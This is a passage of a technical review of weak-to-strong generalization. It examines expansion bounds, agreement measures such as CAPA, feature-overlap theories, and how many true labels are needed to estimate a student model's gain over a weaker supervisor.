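| Positive, unlabeled | 48% | – | 0 | 74.9 |
| All | 100% | – | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The word-count student copied the rule exactly and labelled all other reviews negative. It could have done much better, since the same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on true labels. But a large positive weight on "incredible" and a large negative weight on "horrible" fit the weak labels perfectly, so using other words could not improve the fit.

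The SentenceBERT student couldn't isolate the two words so easily. A review that calls a film "an incredible burden" has nearly the same meaning as one that calls it "a horrible burden", so their representations are probably close together, which makes it hard for a linear classifier to give them opposite answers. The student corrected more than half of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews, net of the errors it introduced. On positive reviews it improved by two points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 between training runs, which isn't good evidence of a gain.

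### Correction and coverage

The 81.8% combines two effects. On reviews that the supervisor labeled, the student can correct the supervisor's errors. The other reviews have no supervisor labels to correct, so the student has to extend what it learned to new kinds of review, which the paper calls coverage expansion.

Nearly all of the improvement here comes from reviews the supervisor left unlabeled. A supervisor that guessed on those reviews would score about 52%, so the student is about 30 points better. Corrections on labeled reviews contribute only about 0.3 of those points, because so few reviews are labeled. Likewise, when researchers discard a supervisor's least confident labels before training, an improvement on the discarded examples doesn't show that the student corrected any label it trained on.

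The same kind of argument bounds the error on unlabeled examples. If the student gets an unlabeled review wrong, it also gets similar reviews wrong, and it disagrees with the supervisor wherever those have right labels. If it gets the review right, it disagrees wherever similar reviews have wrong labels. Suppose the unlabeled reviews expand by $\kappa$ to both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones, and let $L_u$ be the student's error on them. For a perfectly robust student,

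$$D \ge \kappa(1-\alpha)L_u + \kappa\alpha(1-L_u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_u \le \frac{D-\kappa\alpha}{\kappa(1-2\alpha)},$$

unless $L_u$ is already below the threshold $q$. With the numbers from the worked example, this is about 4%.

This bound does not require the supervisor to label a minimum share of the examples. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives an earlier expansion bound for models that train on predicted labels. If that earlier bound were applied to this problem, unlabeled examples would have to count as errors, and the supervisor would have to label at least two thirds of the data.

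### Measuring expansion

Expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur, and a finite dataset may contain no neighbours at all. Few collections of reviews include both a review and its paraphrase. The 2020 self-training paper makes the same point about training sets in general, and *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers there tested the assumption with a generative adversarial network, a model that produces artificial examples. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan instead used language models to write the missing neighbours:

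1. Take a wrongly labeled review, such as a negative one containing "an incredible burden".
2. Have a paraphrasing model rewrite it without "incredible" or "horrible". The result is an unlabeled neighbour.
3. Have GPT-4 paraphrase a sentence of that version so that it includes "horrible". The supervisor labels the new version correctly.
4. Train a student on a random 80% of the labeled reviews. Divide its accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on real, correctly labeled reviews.
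5. Repeat with five students and take the lowest ratio as the estimate of $\kappa$.

The paper proves that, with enough data, such a ratio can't overstate the true expansion by much for any student. The margin of error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of wrongly labeled examples, and grows with the student's complexity. The guarantee is useless at the size of this experiment, because a set of 25,000 reviews contains only one or two hundred wrongly labeled examples of each class, while the classifier has several hundred adjustable weights.

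Finding the lowest ratio over all possible students is also computationally infeasible, so the researchers used five. Another student might have a lower ratio, so the estimate of $\kappa$ is probably too high and the resulting bound too optimistic.

The procedure needs true labels at nearly every step. They are used to identify which weak labels are wrong and which reviews the student gets right. The researchers also used a classifier trained on true labels to reject paraphrases that seemed to change the sentiment. Anyone with all these labels could measure the student's error directly. The paper presents the check as a test of the theory, not as a way to estimate the gain.

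| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error $\alpha$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion $\kappa$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement, highest of five runs | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error, highest of five runs | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bound guarantees a gain on negative reviews but not on positive ones, which matches what happened. Both bounds are also close to the actual errors, but much of this agreement follows from how the researchers measured $\kappa$. If a student gives a review and its paraphrase the same label, its accuracy on paraphrases of wrongly labeled reviews equals its correction rate $c$. The measured ratio is then $c/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting it into the bound gives the student's actual error. The close match is therefore mainly evidence that the student was fairly consistent across paraphrases.

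That consistency is worth measuring directly, because the calculated bounds leave out the term for inputs on which the student isn't robust. For negative reviews, the bounds would no longer guarantee a gain if the student weren't robust on about a quarter of them.

For unlabeled reviews, the bound was 0.37 on negative ones, where the highest error was 0.16, and 0.33 on positive ones, where the highest error was 0.29. The bound for negative reviews is sensitive to small changes in disagreement. Their measured expansion to correctly labeled reviews was only 0.16, so a rise from 0.12 to 0.13 would push the bound above 0.6.

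### How the choice of neighbours affects the result

The theorem holds for any symmetric definition of neighbours, but its usefulness depends on which definition is chosen. If every example's only neighbour is itself, all students are robust, but no wrongly labelled example has a correctly labelled neighbour and $\kappa$ is zero. If all examples with the same true answer are neighbours, $\kappa$ is 1, but a student is fully robust only if it gives the whole class a single answer. Useful definitions lie between these extremes, and the theory doesn't provide a way to find them.

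This makes the theory hard to refute, because a failed check may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong neighbours. For instance, the self-training bound from 2020 requires expansion of more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ in the opposite direction, from wrongly to correctly labelled examples. For positive reviews this threshold is 0.49, and Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan measured only 0.32. They acknowledge that the condition might hold with a different neighbourhood.

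Expansion does give a plausible reason why some systematic errors are easier to copy than others. In one simulation by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor mislabels the longest questions. A paraphrase of a long question is usually long too, so most of its neighbours also have wrong labels, and a student can learn the mistake while still labelling similar questions consistently. Under the two-word rule, a paraphrase of a mislabelled question can easily get the correct label, so those errors should be harder to copy.

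Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, define neighbours by shared patterns instead of paraphrases. Some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The supervisor labels the examples with both patterns well using the easy one. The student can learn the hard pattern from these examples and apply it where the supervisor is unreliable. Shin and colleagues adapt the expansion bound to this definition and stress that the bound depends heavily on how neighbours are defined.

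They tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using the same supervisor and student models as EleutherAI, and on nine datasets where hand-written rules supplied the labels. To find overlapping examples without true labels, they treated the examples the supervisor was least confident about as containing only the hard pattern. From the rest, they selected as overlapping those whose representations aligned most closely with that group. They then trained students on mixtures with different shares of overlapping examples.

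Students generally improved as the share of overlapping examples rose. On some datasets they approached the strong ceiling, and on others they only matched the supervisor. They did worse than the supervisor where there were too few overlapping examples or the method identified them poorly. The results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. Raising the share of overlapping examples also removes the examples on which the supervisor was least confident, so the students may have improved partly because their labels were more accurate. A simulation with known patterns gives clearer evidence, because most of the improvement was on examples with only the hard pattern, as the theory predicts.

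*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses the expansion bounds to justify filtering out unreliable weak labels, because filtering lowers $\alpha$. The argument works only if the remaining examples still expand. Mistakenly removing a correctly labelled example can remove the neighbour that would have helped the student correct an error.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) make a more general criticism in *DC-W2S*, calling the existing theory post hoc because it can explain a gain afterwards but gives little help in choosing training data when nobody has the true labels. They train a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another, using labels from several automated judges. Each step gets one score for how much the judges agree about it and another for how much they agree about its 20 nearest neighbours. The researchers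 use these scores to help choose which steps to train on, and they report competitive performance with fewer weakly labeled steps.

Choosing neighbours by wording is natural but can also fail in their task, because two reasoning steps can have almost the same wording but concern unrelated genes. The truth of one is then weak evidence about the other. Chan and colleagues therefore compare steps by wording only after selecting those that involve similar genes. Even then, their scores measure agreement among the judges, not correctness, so similar steps get high scores if all the judges make the same mistake about them. Their version of the bound avoids this problem by assuming that each label's estimated reliability equals its true probability of being right, and checking that assumption again requires true labels.

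## Predicting gain from differences between the two models

An evaluator can measure disagreement and misfit only after training the student. A forecast made before training would help someone choose a supervisor or decide whether to train a student. Researchers have tried to make such forecasts by comparing the two models' answers or their internal representations.

### Agreement beyond chance

How often two models agree depends heavily on how accurate they are. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If their accuracy is 50% and their errors are still unrelated, they agree on only 50%.

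Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be their accuracies. Then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = A_1A_2 + (1-A_1)(1-A_2), \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

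A value of 0 means the errors overlap as much as those of unrelated models would, and 1 means the two models fail on exactly the same questions. In the earlier example, three students each agreed with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 85% of questions. Error consistency is 0.61 for the student with 79% accuracy, 0.64 for the one with 70% and 0.67 for the one with 61%, so it distinguishes students with the same raw agreement.

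Goel and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores confidence. A model that gives "yes" 51% and one that gives it 49% count as opposites, while 51% and 99% count as the same. Their alternative, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the probabilities directly. If $p_1(i)$ and $p_2(i)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $i$, the observed agreement is

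$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_i p_1(i)\,p_2(i).$$

This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,h,$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The factor $h$ is the average of $1/(\text{number of options}-1)$, which assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA combines the two terms in the same way as error consistency:

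$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}}-c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Goel and colleagues work through a case with two yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Model 1, probability of "yes" | Model 2, probability of "yes" | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | yes |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | no |

The observed agreement is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$ on the first question and $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$ on the second, for an average of 0.61. Each model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.55, so the chance agreement is $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$, and CAPA is $0.105/0.495=0.21$. Error consistency is 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

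Only the chance agreement depends on the true labels; the observed agreement can be computed without them. If the true answer to the second question were "yes", the models' predictions would be unchanged, but $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ would rise to 0.85 and 0.65 and CAPA would fall to 0.01. An evaluator needs the labels only to estimate these two averages, so a sample of trusted labels is enough.

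CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. An exact copy of Model 1 would have a CAPA of only 0.49 with the original, because two random draws from the same uncertain probabilities often differ. A low CAPA can therefore result from the models' uncertainty rather than from differences in what they know.

### Similarity and improvement in 180 training runs

Goel and colleagues expected a student to learn more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own. They tested this on the 12 model pairs described earlier, which combine four supervisors of roughly one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion. They trained each pair on 15 yes-or-no tasks, for a total of 180 runs.

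Similarity was measured before any weak-to-strong training, so it might help predict the gain from that training. At that point, the supervisor had already been fine-tuned on true labels, while the student was the strong model with only a newly trained classifier on top.

For all 12 pairs, students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. Over all runs, the correlation between CAPA and improvement was −0.85. Error consistency predicted improvement almost as well, which suggests that the confidence problem doesn't explain the result. A third measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' probabilities, showed the same trend with more scatter. Only this third measure can be computed without true labels.

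The improvement in this study is the student's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, so it equals the student's gain over the supervisor plus the supervisor's initial lead over the student. A student that only caught up with its supervisor would have improved without any gain. On average, the lead made up more than half of the improvement.

A large accuracy gap between the two models lowers their similarity, as measured by error consistency. If one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 60%, they must differ on at least 30%, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.29, whereas two equally accurate models could reach 1. A student that starts far behind its supervisor therefore has low similarity to it and a lot of room to improve, whether or not the two models have different knowledge.

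When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35, and the variance explained fell from 72% to 12%. The correlation is the same for the gain over the supervisor, because that gain differs from the quantity they used only by the accuracy gap, which the calculation holds fixed. Accuracy differences therefore account for much of the relation but apparently not all of it.

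Even the remaining correlation is less certain than 180 runs would suggest. Similarity varied mostly from task to task and very little between model pairs on the same task, so the runs are closer to 15 independent observations. With only 15, a correlation at least as strong as −0.35 would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. The small variation within each task also means that the study provides little evidence about which of several supervisors to choose for a given task.

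The researchers left out three weaker supervisors after finding that students trained on their labels sometimes got worse. In those cases the supervisor was less accurate than the student had been before training. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how improvement happens, but these are the cases a forecaster would most want to be warned about. Similarity alone can't be used to identify them, because a supervisor that guesses at random has a CAPA of about zero with any student, and a student can't learn anything useful from its labels.

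### Combining what both models know

Goel and colleagues estimated the higher ceiling, 14.1 points above the initial student instead of 11.2, by counting a test question as solved if either the supervisor or the strong model trained on true labels answered it correctly. Reaching that ceiling would require knowing which model to believe on every question where they differ.

Some of the extra 2.9 points may be due to chance. The researchers found that training on a different random half of the data changed about 10% of a model's predictions. If that rate holds across the test questions, two equally accurate copies of the strong model would disagree so that each is right and the other wrong on about 5% of all the questions. Counting a question as correct when either copy gets it right would raise the ceiling by about five points, more than the supervisor does, even though the copies have the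 same pretraining.

There is better evidence that students acquire some of the supervisor's knowledge. On test questions that the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time when the supervisor was right, but about 12% of the time when the supervisor was wrong too. Questions that both models get wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

Students copied the supervisor more on the examples they trained on. There, they answered correctly on 56% of the questions that only the ceiling model got right and 59% of those that only the supervisor got right. On test questions, the figures were 72% and 42%. The students' answers to new questions were closer to what the strong model would have answered anyway, whether right or wrong.

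### Stronger models make more similar errors

If similar models gain less from each other, it matters whether models are becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, as measured by CAPA.

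More capable models may also be more confident, which would raise CAPA by itself. But the trend also appeared in error consistency and in a version of CAPA that uses only each model's top answer, so confidence can't be the whole explanation. The Jensen–Shannon measure showed no clear trend. The increase was steeper for models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar instruction data. Question difficulty explained little of the overall trend.

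Goel and colleagues infer that training one model on another's labels may bring smaller gains in future. This is plausible, but they compared models of similar ability, whereas a weak supervisor and a strong student differ in ability by design. They also included no human supervisors. The link between similarity and improvement remains a correlation, because nobody has made two models less similar without changing their abilities.

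Shared errors also make it harder to check a student. Without true labels, an evaluator might use a third language model to judge which is right when student and supervisor disagree. Goel and colleagues tested nine language models as judges and found that they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge related to the student could therefore count errors the student introduced as corrections.

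### Overlap between the models' features

Two models can give similar answers for different reasons, so theorists have also compared the features the models compute from each input. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyzes a supervisor and a student that are linear functions of fixed features. The supervisor learns from $n$ noisy true labels, and the student learns from $N$ weak labels.

Suppose the supervisor's features span $d_w$ dimensions and the student's span $d_s$. Their overlap $o$ is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces. It is zero if the spaces are perpendicular and equals the smaller of $d_w$ and $d_s$ if one contains the other. For features with a Gaussian distribution, the part of the error that comes from noise in the true labels changes by the factor

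$$\frac{\text{student's variance}}{\text{supervisor's variance}} = \frac{o + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-o)}{d_w}.$$

The student inherits the noise in the features it shares with the supervisor, and more weak labels don't reduce it. Noise in the supervisor's other features acts as random label noise, so it averages out as the number of weak labels $N$ grows. If $d_w = 200$, $d_s = 100$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the student keeps 14.5% of the supervisor's variance when the overlap is 10 and 50.5% when it is 90.

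In the researchers' example, a supervisor recognizes a car's brand from the shape of the body, and a student recognizes it from the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about certain shapes have no consistent relation to logos, so the student can't learn them.

The formula leaves out error from features that a model lacks, because the theory assumes that both models can represent the truth almost exactly, with approximation error far below the label noise. This assumption limits how far low overlap can help, because the student also has to learn the truth through the shared features. In the theory's Gaussian setting, the student would learn nothing from the weak labels if the spaces were perpendicular. The ideal overlap is small but still contains the whole truth, and checking for that requires true labels.

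In simulations, the measured errors closely matched the formulas, and PGR was higher with less overlap. But the true answers in the simulated data are very small, with an average square of about 0.0003 compared with a noise variance of 0.01. At the lowest overlap, the supervisor's features account for only about a fifth of that average square. With 1,000 true labels, noise alone gives the supervisor an error of 0.0025, so a model that always answered zero would have a lower error. The simulations confirm that students remove noise, but they hardly test whether a student with little overlap can still learn the task.

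The tests on real models have a different problem. In one, the student was CLIP, an image model with 768 features, the supervisors were five ResNet image classifiers with 512 or 2,048 features, and the task was to estimate people's ages from photos. The researchers compared spaces of different sizes by matching them with a random matrix, which removes any real correspondence between the models' features. Two randomly oriented spaces have an expected overlap of $d_s d_w/D$, where $D$ is the total number of dimensions. The last column below uses the smaller of the two models' feature counts for $D$.

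| Supervisor | $d_w$ | Reported overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The reported overlaps therefore contain almost no information about what the models have in common. Overlap as a share of $d_w$ takes only two values, about 0.87 for the two ResNets with 512 features and 0.58 for the three with 2,048. PGR tended to be higher for the ResNets with 2,048 features, as the theory predicts, but one could have predicted this from the number of features alone. In a test with colored digits, the supervisors with 2,048 features again had much lower reported overlap than those with 512.

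Another set of tests supports the theory without relying on measured overlap. When the researchers added random errors to the training labels, PGR rose for faces, digits and film-review sentiment, as one would expect if students mainly remove noise. However, a higher PGR doesn't mean that the student became more accurate.

### What the student can learn and the supervisor cannot

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoid the matching problem by comparing examples instead of features. For each model, they compute a table $K$ of how similar its representations of every two examples are. With $n$ examples, both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, however many features the models have. Each table gives a matrix

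$$P = \tfrac1n K\left(\tfrac1n K + \lambda I\right)^{-1},$$

which keeps the patterns of labels that the model can fit and shrinks the rest. The number $\lambda$ represents regularization.

Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be these matrices for supervisor and student, and let $y$ be the list of true answers. The supervisor misses roughly $(I-P_w)\,y$. The student learns only the part of this mistake that it can fit, so the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the strong ceiling is approximately

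$$\tfrac1n\left\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\right\|^2.$$

This resembles the blind-spot penalty that Wu and colleagues derived for linear regression.

The expression still contains the true answers $y$, which Xue and colleagues remove by taking the worst case over all $y$ of a given size. Computing the resulting norm, $\|P_s(I-P_w)\|$, requires only unlabeled examples and the two pretrained models. A low value means the supervisor can represent nearly everything the student can, so the student should end up close to its ceiling.

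One of the paper's examples shows how much the worst case can overstate the student's error. The true answer $y$ has a variance of 1, and the student has a feature equal to $y$. The supervisor has only a noisy version, with 60% signal and 40% noise by variance. It predicts $0.6y$ plus noise, with an error of 0.4. The student predicts only $0.6y$ on new examples, with an error of 0.16, so the gain is 0.24. The squared norm, an upper limit on the student's error, is 0.4, the same as the supervisor's error. A second version of the measure, $\|P_s(I-P_w)P_s\|$, gives the student's exact error of 0.16, though the two versions performed similarly in the experiments.

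The student in this example can also reproduce its training labels almost perfectly and still have an error of only 0.16 on new inputs. It fits the supervisor's noise using many small features that don't recur in new examples. Misfit on the training data would therefore be near zero and wouldn't reflect the correction at all.

The theory assumes squared loss, fixed representations and enough data to estimate each representation's main components reliably. It also assumes that the remaining components are small or close to uniform noise. The user has to decide where the main components end and how large $\lambda$ should be, and tuning these settings for the best forecast would require true labels.

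Xue and colleagues tested the measure by fixing the student and varying the supervisor.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three molecular properties | head only |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 embedding models | two sets of moral judgments | head only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA | whole model |

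The researchers report a strong rank correlation between the measure and the student's true error on all eight datasets. The third experiment is the most demanding because fine-tuning changes the representations, so they used the pretrained models' internal activations as a stand-in. Activations from across the layers worked better than those from the last layer alone.

The measure also captured more than the supervisor's size. Some small supervisors in the molecular experiment produced better students than larger ones, probably because they had been pretrained for longer. Among the smaller language models, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error on CosmosQA, while the number of activations correlated poorly. This is a harder test than the one Charikar and colleagues used for their misfit rule, where choosing the widest supervisor worked as well as following the rule. Still,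 part of the correlation may reflect the general quality of the supervisors, since a better supervisor usually produces a better student.

The experiments predict the student's error, not its gain. If a supervisor could express every possible answer, the norm would be zero and the student would do well, but the supervisor might have no errors to correct. The student's error is more useful for choosing a supervisor. The measure also can't distinguish between tasks that use the same inputs. For a set of film reviews, it gives the same forecast whether the task is to identify positive reviews or reviews that mention the weather. This is an instance of the general proof that no label-free measure can determine the gain without assumptions.

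The two theories are compatible because they concern different features, even though one favors differences between the models and the other favors supervisors that cover the student's features. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the student benefits from features that only the supervisor has, because noise in those features averages out. For Xue and colleagues, the student does worse when the supervisor lacks some of the student's features, because the weak labels may omit something the student could have learned. A supervisor with all of the student's features and many more would do well under both theories.

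### When the models differ only in size

As described earlier, early stopping produces a gain in the random-feature networks that Oliveira and Paquette study. Comparing the two models' features would predict no gain, because the student is only a wider version of the supervisor.

Their analysis also explains why the best possible student error is the square of the supervisor's. Suppose the true answer is a single pattern with a variance of 1. A supervisor of limited width captures only a fraction $1-r$ of it, where

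$$r = \frac{\nu}{\psi+\nu}.$$

Here $\psi$ measures how strongly the network's features express the pattern, and $\nu$ is a threshold that falls as the supervisor gets wider. The supervisor's output is $(1-r)\,y$ plus spurious patterns, and its total error is $r$. A student that stops training at the right time can avoid nearly all the spurious patterns, but it cannot recover the missing fraction $r$, which leaves an error of $r^2$. With $r = 0.4$, the supervisor's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, as in the example by Xue and colleagues.

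This limits the gain. If the supervisor's error is a share $L$ of the variance in the true answers, the gain can't exceed $L - L^2$. That is 9 percentage points for a supervisor with an error of 10%, and at most 25 for any supervisor. The limit applies to the paper's approximate formulas and assumes the supervisor trained on unlimited true data.

Whether the student reaches the limit depends on the true answer. If it combines simple and complex patterns, the student may need to stop training early to avoid errors on the simple ones but late to learn the complex ones. Oliveira and Paquette give examples in which no single stopping time works for both, and the improvement falls short of the square. Someone who knew the width and the features could compute $\psi$ and $\nu$ without any labels, but would need true labels to learn which patterns make up the true answer and when to stop.

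## What unlabeled data can show and how many true labels are needed

With enough unlabeled examples, an evaluator can compute everything about the gain in squared error except one number. Li and Cai work out what that number measures, which assumptions can substitute for knowing it, and how many trusted labels are needed to estimate it.

### The one unknown number

Let $q = w - s$ be the part of the weak labels that the student did not absorb. Its average square is the misfit $M$. Substituting $w = s + q$ into the first section's formula for the gain gives

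$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{M + 2\,\mathbb{E}[sq]}_{\text{computable}} \;-\; \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}[yq]}_{\text{needs the truth}}.$$

The unknown number is $\mathbb{E}[yq]$, the overlap between the truth $y$ and the part $q$ that the student left out. It is positive if $q$ agrees with $y$ on average and negative if it disagrees.

For a student that finds the exact least-squares fit in a linear class, $q$ has no overlap with anything the student can represent. That includes $s$ itself, so the formula shrinks to

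$$\text{gain} = M - 2\,\mathbb{E}[yq].$$

If the student can also represent the truth, the last term vanishes and the gain equals the misfit, as in the projection theorem. This condition, realizability, is sufficient but not necessary. Let $a$, $c$ and $d$ be independent coin flips, each $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the truth is $a + d$, the supervisor predicts $2a + c$, and the student can represent only multiples of $a$. The student learns $2a$. It misses $d$, but the only part of the supervisor's prediction it discards is $c$, which is uncorrelated with the truth. The supervisor's error is 3, the student's is 2, and the gain of 1 equals the misfit.

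If a student shrinks its predictions or stops training early, the term $2\,\mathbb{E}[sq]$ remains. An evaluator can compute it, but realizability no longer removes the unknown term. In the earlier example of a rule that halves every label, a correct supervisor label of 1 gives $0.25 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.25$.

### Identical predictions, opposite gains

In the coin-flip example from the first section, the supervisor predicts $2a+b+c$ and the student learns $2a+b$. The truth is $\tfrac12a+c$ in World 1 and its negative in World 2. In both worlds, $q = c$ and $M = 1$. The overlap is $+1$ in World 1, so the gain is $1-2=-1$, and $-1$ in World 2, so the gain is $1+2=3$.

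Li and Cai's full example has another supervisor, which predicts $-2a+b-c$ and whose student learns $-2a+b$.

| | World 1: student's error | World 1: gain | World 2: student's error | World 2: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 4.25 | −1 | 8.25 | +3 |
| Supervisor 2 | 8.25 | +3 | 4.25 | −1 |

Which student is better depends on the world. Any procedure that uses no true labels, however many students it trains, will get the sign of supervisor 1's gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. In both worlds, the worse student has the larger gain because its supervisor made more errors, which left more room for improvement. Someone choosing a student should therefore compare the students' errors, not their gains.

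It is possible to make a sensible choice without knowing which world is the real one. A student trained on the average of the two supervisors' labels predicts $b$ and has an error of 2.25 in either world, lower than the error of any single supervisor or student in the table's two worlds. The best possible mixture would have an error of 2.

Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem in general, because comparing their labels shows how their errors differ but not what error they share. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the weak labels unchanged.

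### Why a supervisor's accuracy does not settle its value

An evaluator who knows only the supervisor's true error can't determine the gain. A least-squares student's error equals the strong ceiling's error plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. Suppose the ceiling's error is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, made up of components of size 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its error is $2+1=3$ and the gain is 2. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is $2+4=6$ and the gain is −1.

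With a supervisor error of 5 and a ceiling error of 2, the gain could be anything from −2 to 3. Supervisor accuracy is still informative on average. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their students' accuracy was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed in random directions. It fell to 0.34 when the share of error that the student could learn varied more between supervisors. Li and Cai constructed these supervisors, so the simulation doesn't show how often real ones behave this way.

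### Assumptions that can replace labels

Someone who knows exactly how a supervisor was trained can recover part of the truth from its predictions. If the supervisor is a least-squares fit on known features, its predictions reveal the part of the truth that those features can express. Only the part that no supervisor's features can express remains unknown. Li and Cai prove that the recovered part is enough to determine every gain if and only if no student puts any weight on the unknown part.

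Students can easily violate that condition. Suppose the truth is $a+b+2c$ or $a+b-2c$. One supervisor sees only $a$ and predicts it perfectly, and another does the same for $b$, so each has an error of 5. The student has a single feature, $a-b+2c$, and after training on the first supervisor's labels, it predicts one sixth of that feature. This prediction includes a guess about $c$ that neither supervisor's labels support. The gain is about 0.17 if the truth contains $+2c$ and −2.5 if it contains $-2c$. A fine-tuned language model also doesn't follow a known equation this closely.

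A bound from outside can also help. If the part of the truth that a least-squares student can't represent has an average square of at most $\rho^2$, the gain lies between

$$M - 2\rho\sqrt{M} \quad\text{and}\quad M + 2\rho\sqrt{M}.$$

In the coin-flip example, $\rho = 1$ gives a range from −1 to 3, and the two worlds are its endpoints. A bound of 0.4 on $\rho$ would narrow the range to between 0.2 and 1.8, which guarantees a gain. This follows the earlier rule that the gain is positive when the ceiling's error is below a quarter of the misfit. Unlabeled data can't confirm the bound, so the bound has to come from knowledge of the task.

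### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A much older approach assumes that classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a method that estimates the true answers and the classifiers' error rates together. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how reliable each classifier is. It then recomputes the answers, giving reliable classifiers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A poor starting guess can lead to a poor solution.

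Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, rank classifiers directly from how their answers vary together. The key assumption is conditional independence: among questions with the same true answer, one classifier's mistakes carry no information about another's. For classifiers that are equally accurate on "yes" and "no" questions, it implies

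$$2\,(\text{agreement of } i \text{ and } j) - 1 = (2A_i-1)(2A_j-1),$$

where $A_i$ and $A_j$ are their accuracies. Three classifiers give three such equations for three unknowns. If they agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the solution is that they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. (It could also be 10%, 20% and 30%, so one has to assume that most of them beat guessing.) Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that estimates of this kind converge to the true accuracies as unlabeled data grow, again under independence.

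A supervisor and its student provide only one equation for two unknowns, and they aren't independent, since the student learned from the supervisor. Adding an independent judge shows how badly the method can go wrong. In the earlier example, the student is 79% accurate, the supervisor is 70% accurate, and they agree on 85% of questions. An independent judge that is right 80% of the time agrees with the supervisor on 62% of questions and with the student on 67.4%.

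| | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred by assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 85% |
| Student | 79% | just over 100% |
| Judge | 80% | 67% |

The copied errors make the supervisor and student look reliable and the judge look the worst, although the judge is the most accurate of the three. Parisi and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which a group of classifiers they call a cartel predicts some target other than the truth. Agreement within the cartel measures how well its members predict that target. Their weighted vote can tolerate a small cartel among many classifiers, but the supervisor and student make up two thirds of this panel.

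The judge is still useful if its errors are unrelated to those of both models. One can then ignore the agreement between supervisor and student and use

$$\text{gain} = \frac{(\text{judge's agreement with student}) - (\text{judge's agreement with supervisor})}{2A_{\text{judge}}-1}.$$

Here the estimated gain is $0.054/0.6$, or nine points, which is correct. True labels are needed only to measure the judge's accuracy, and any judge better than chance gives the right sign. But if mistakes shared by the judge and the student raised their agreement by three points, the estimated gain would rise by five. This is another reason to be cautious about using a language model as the judge.

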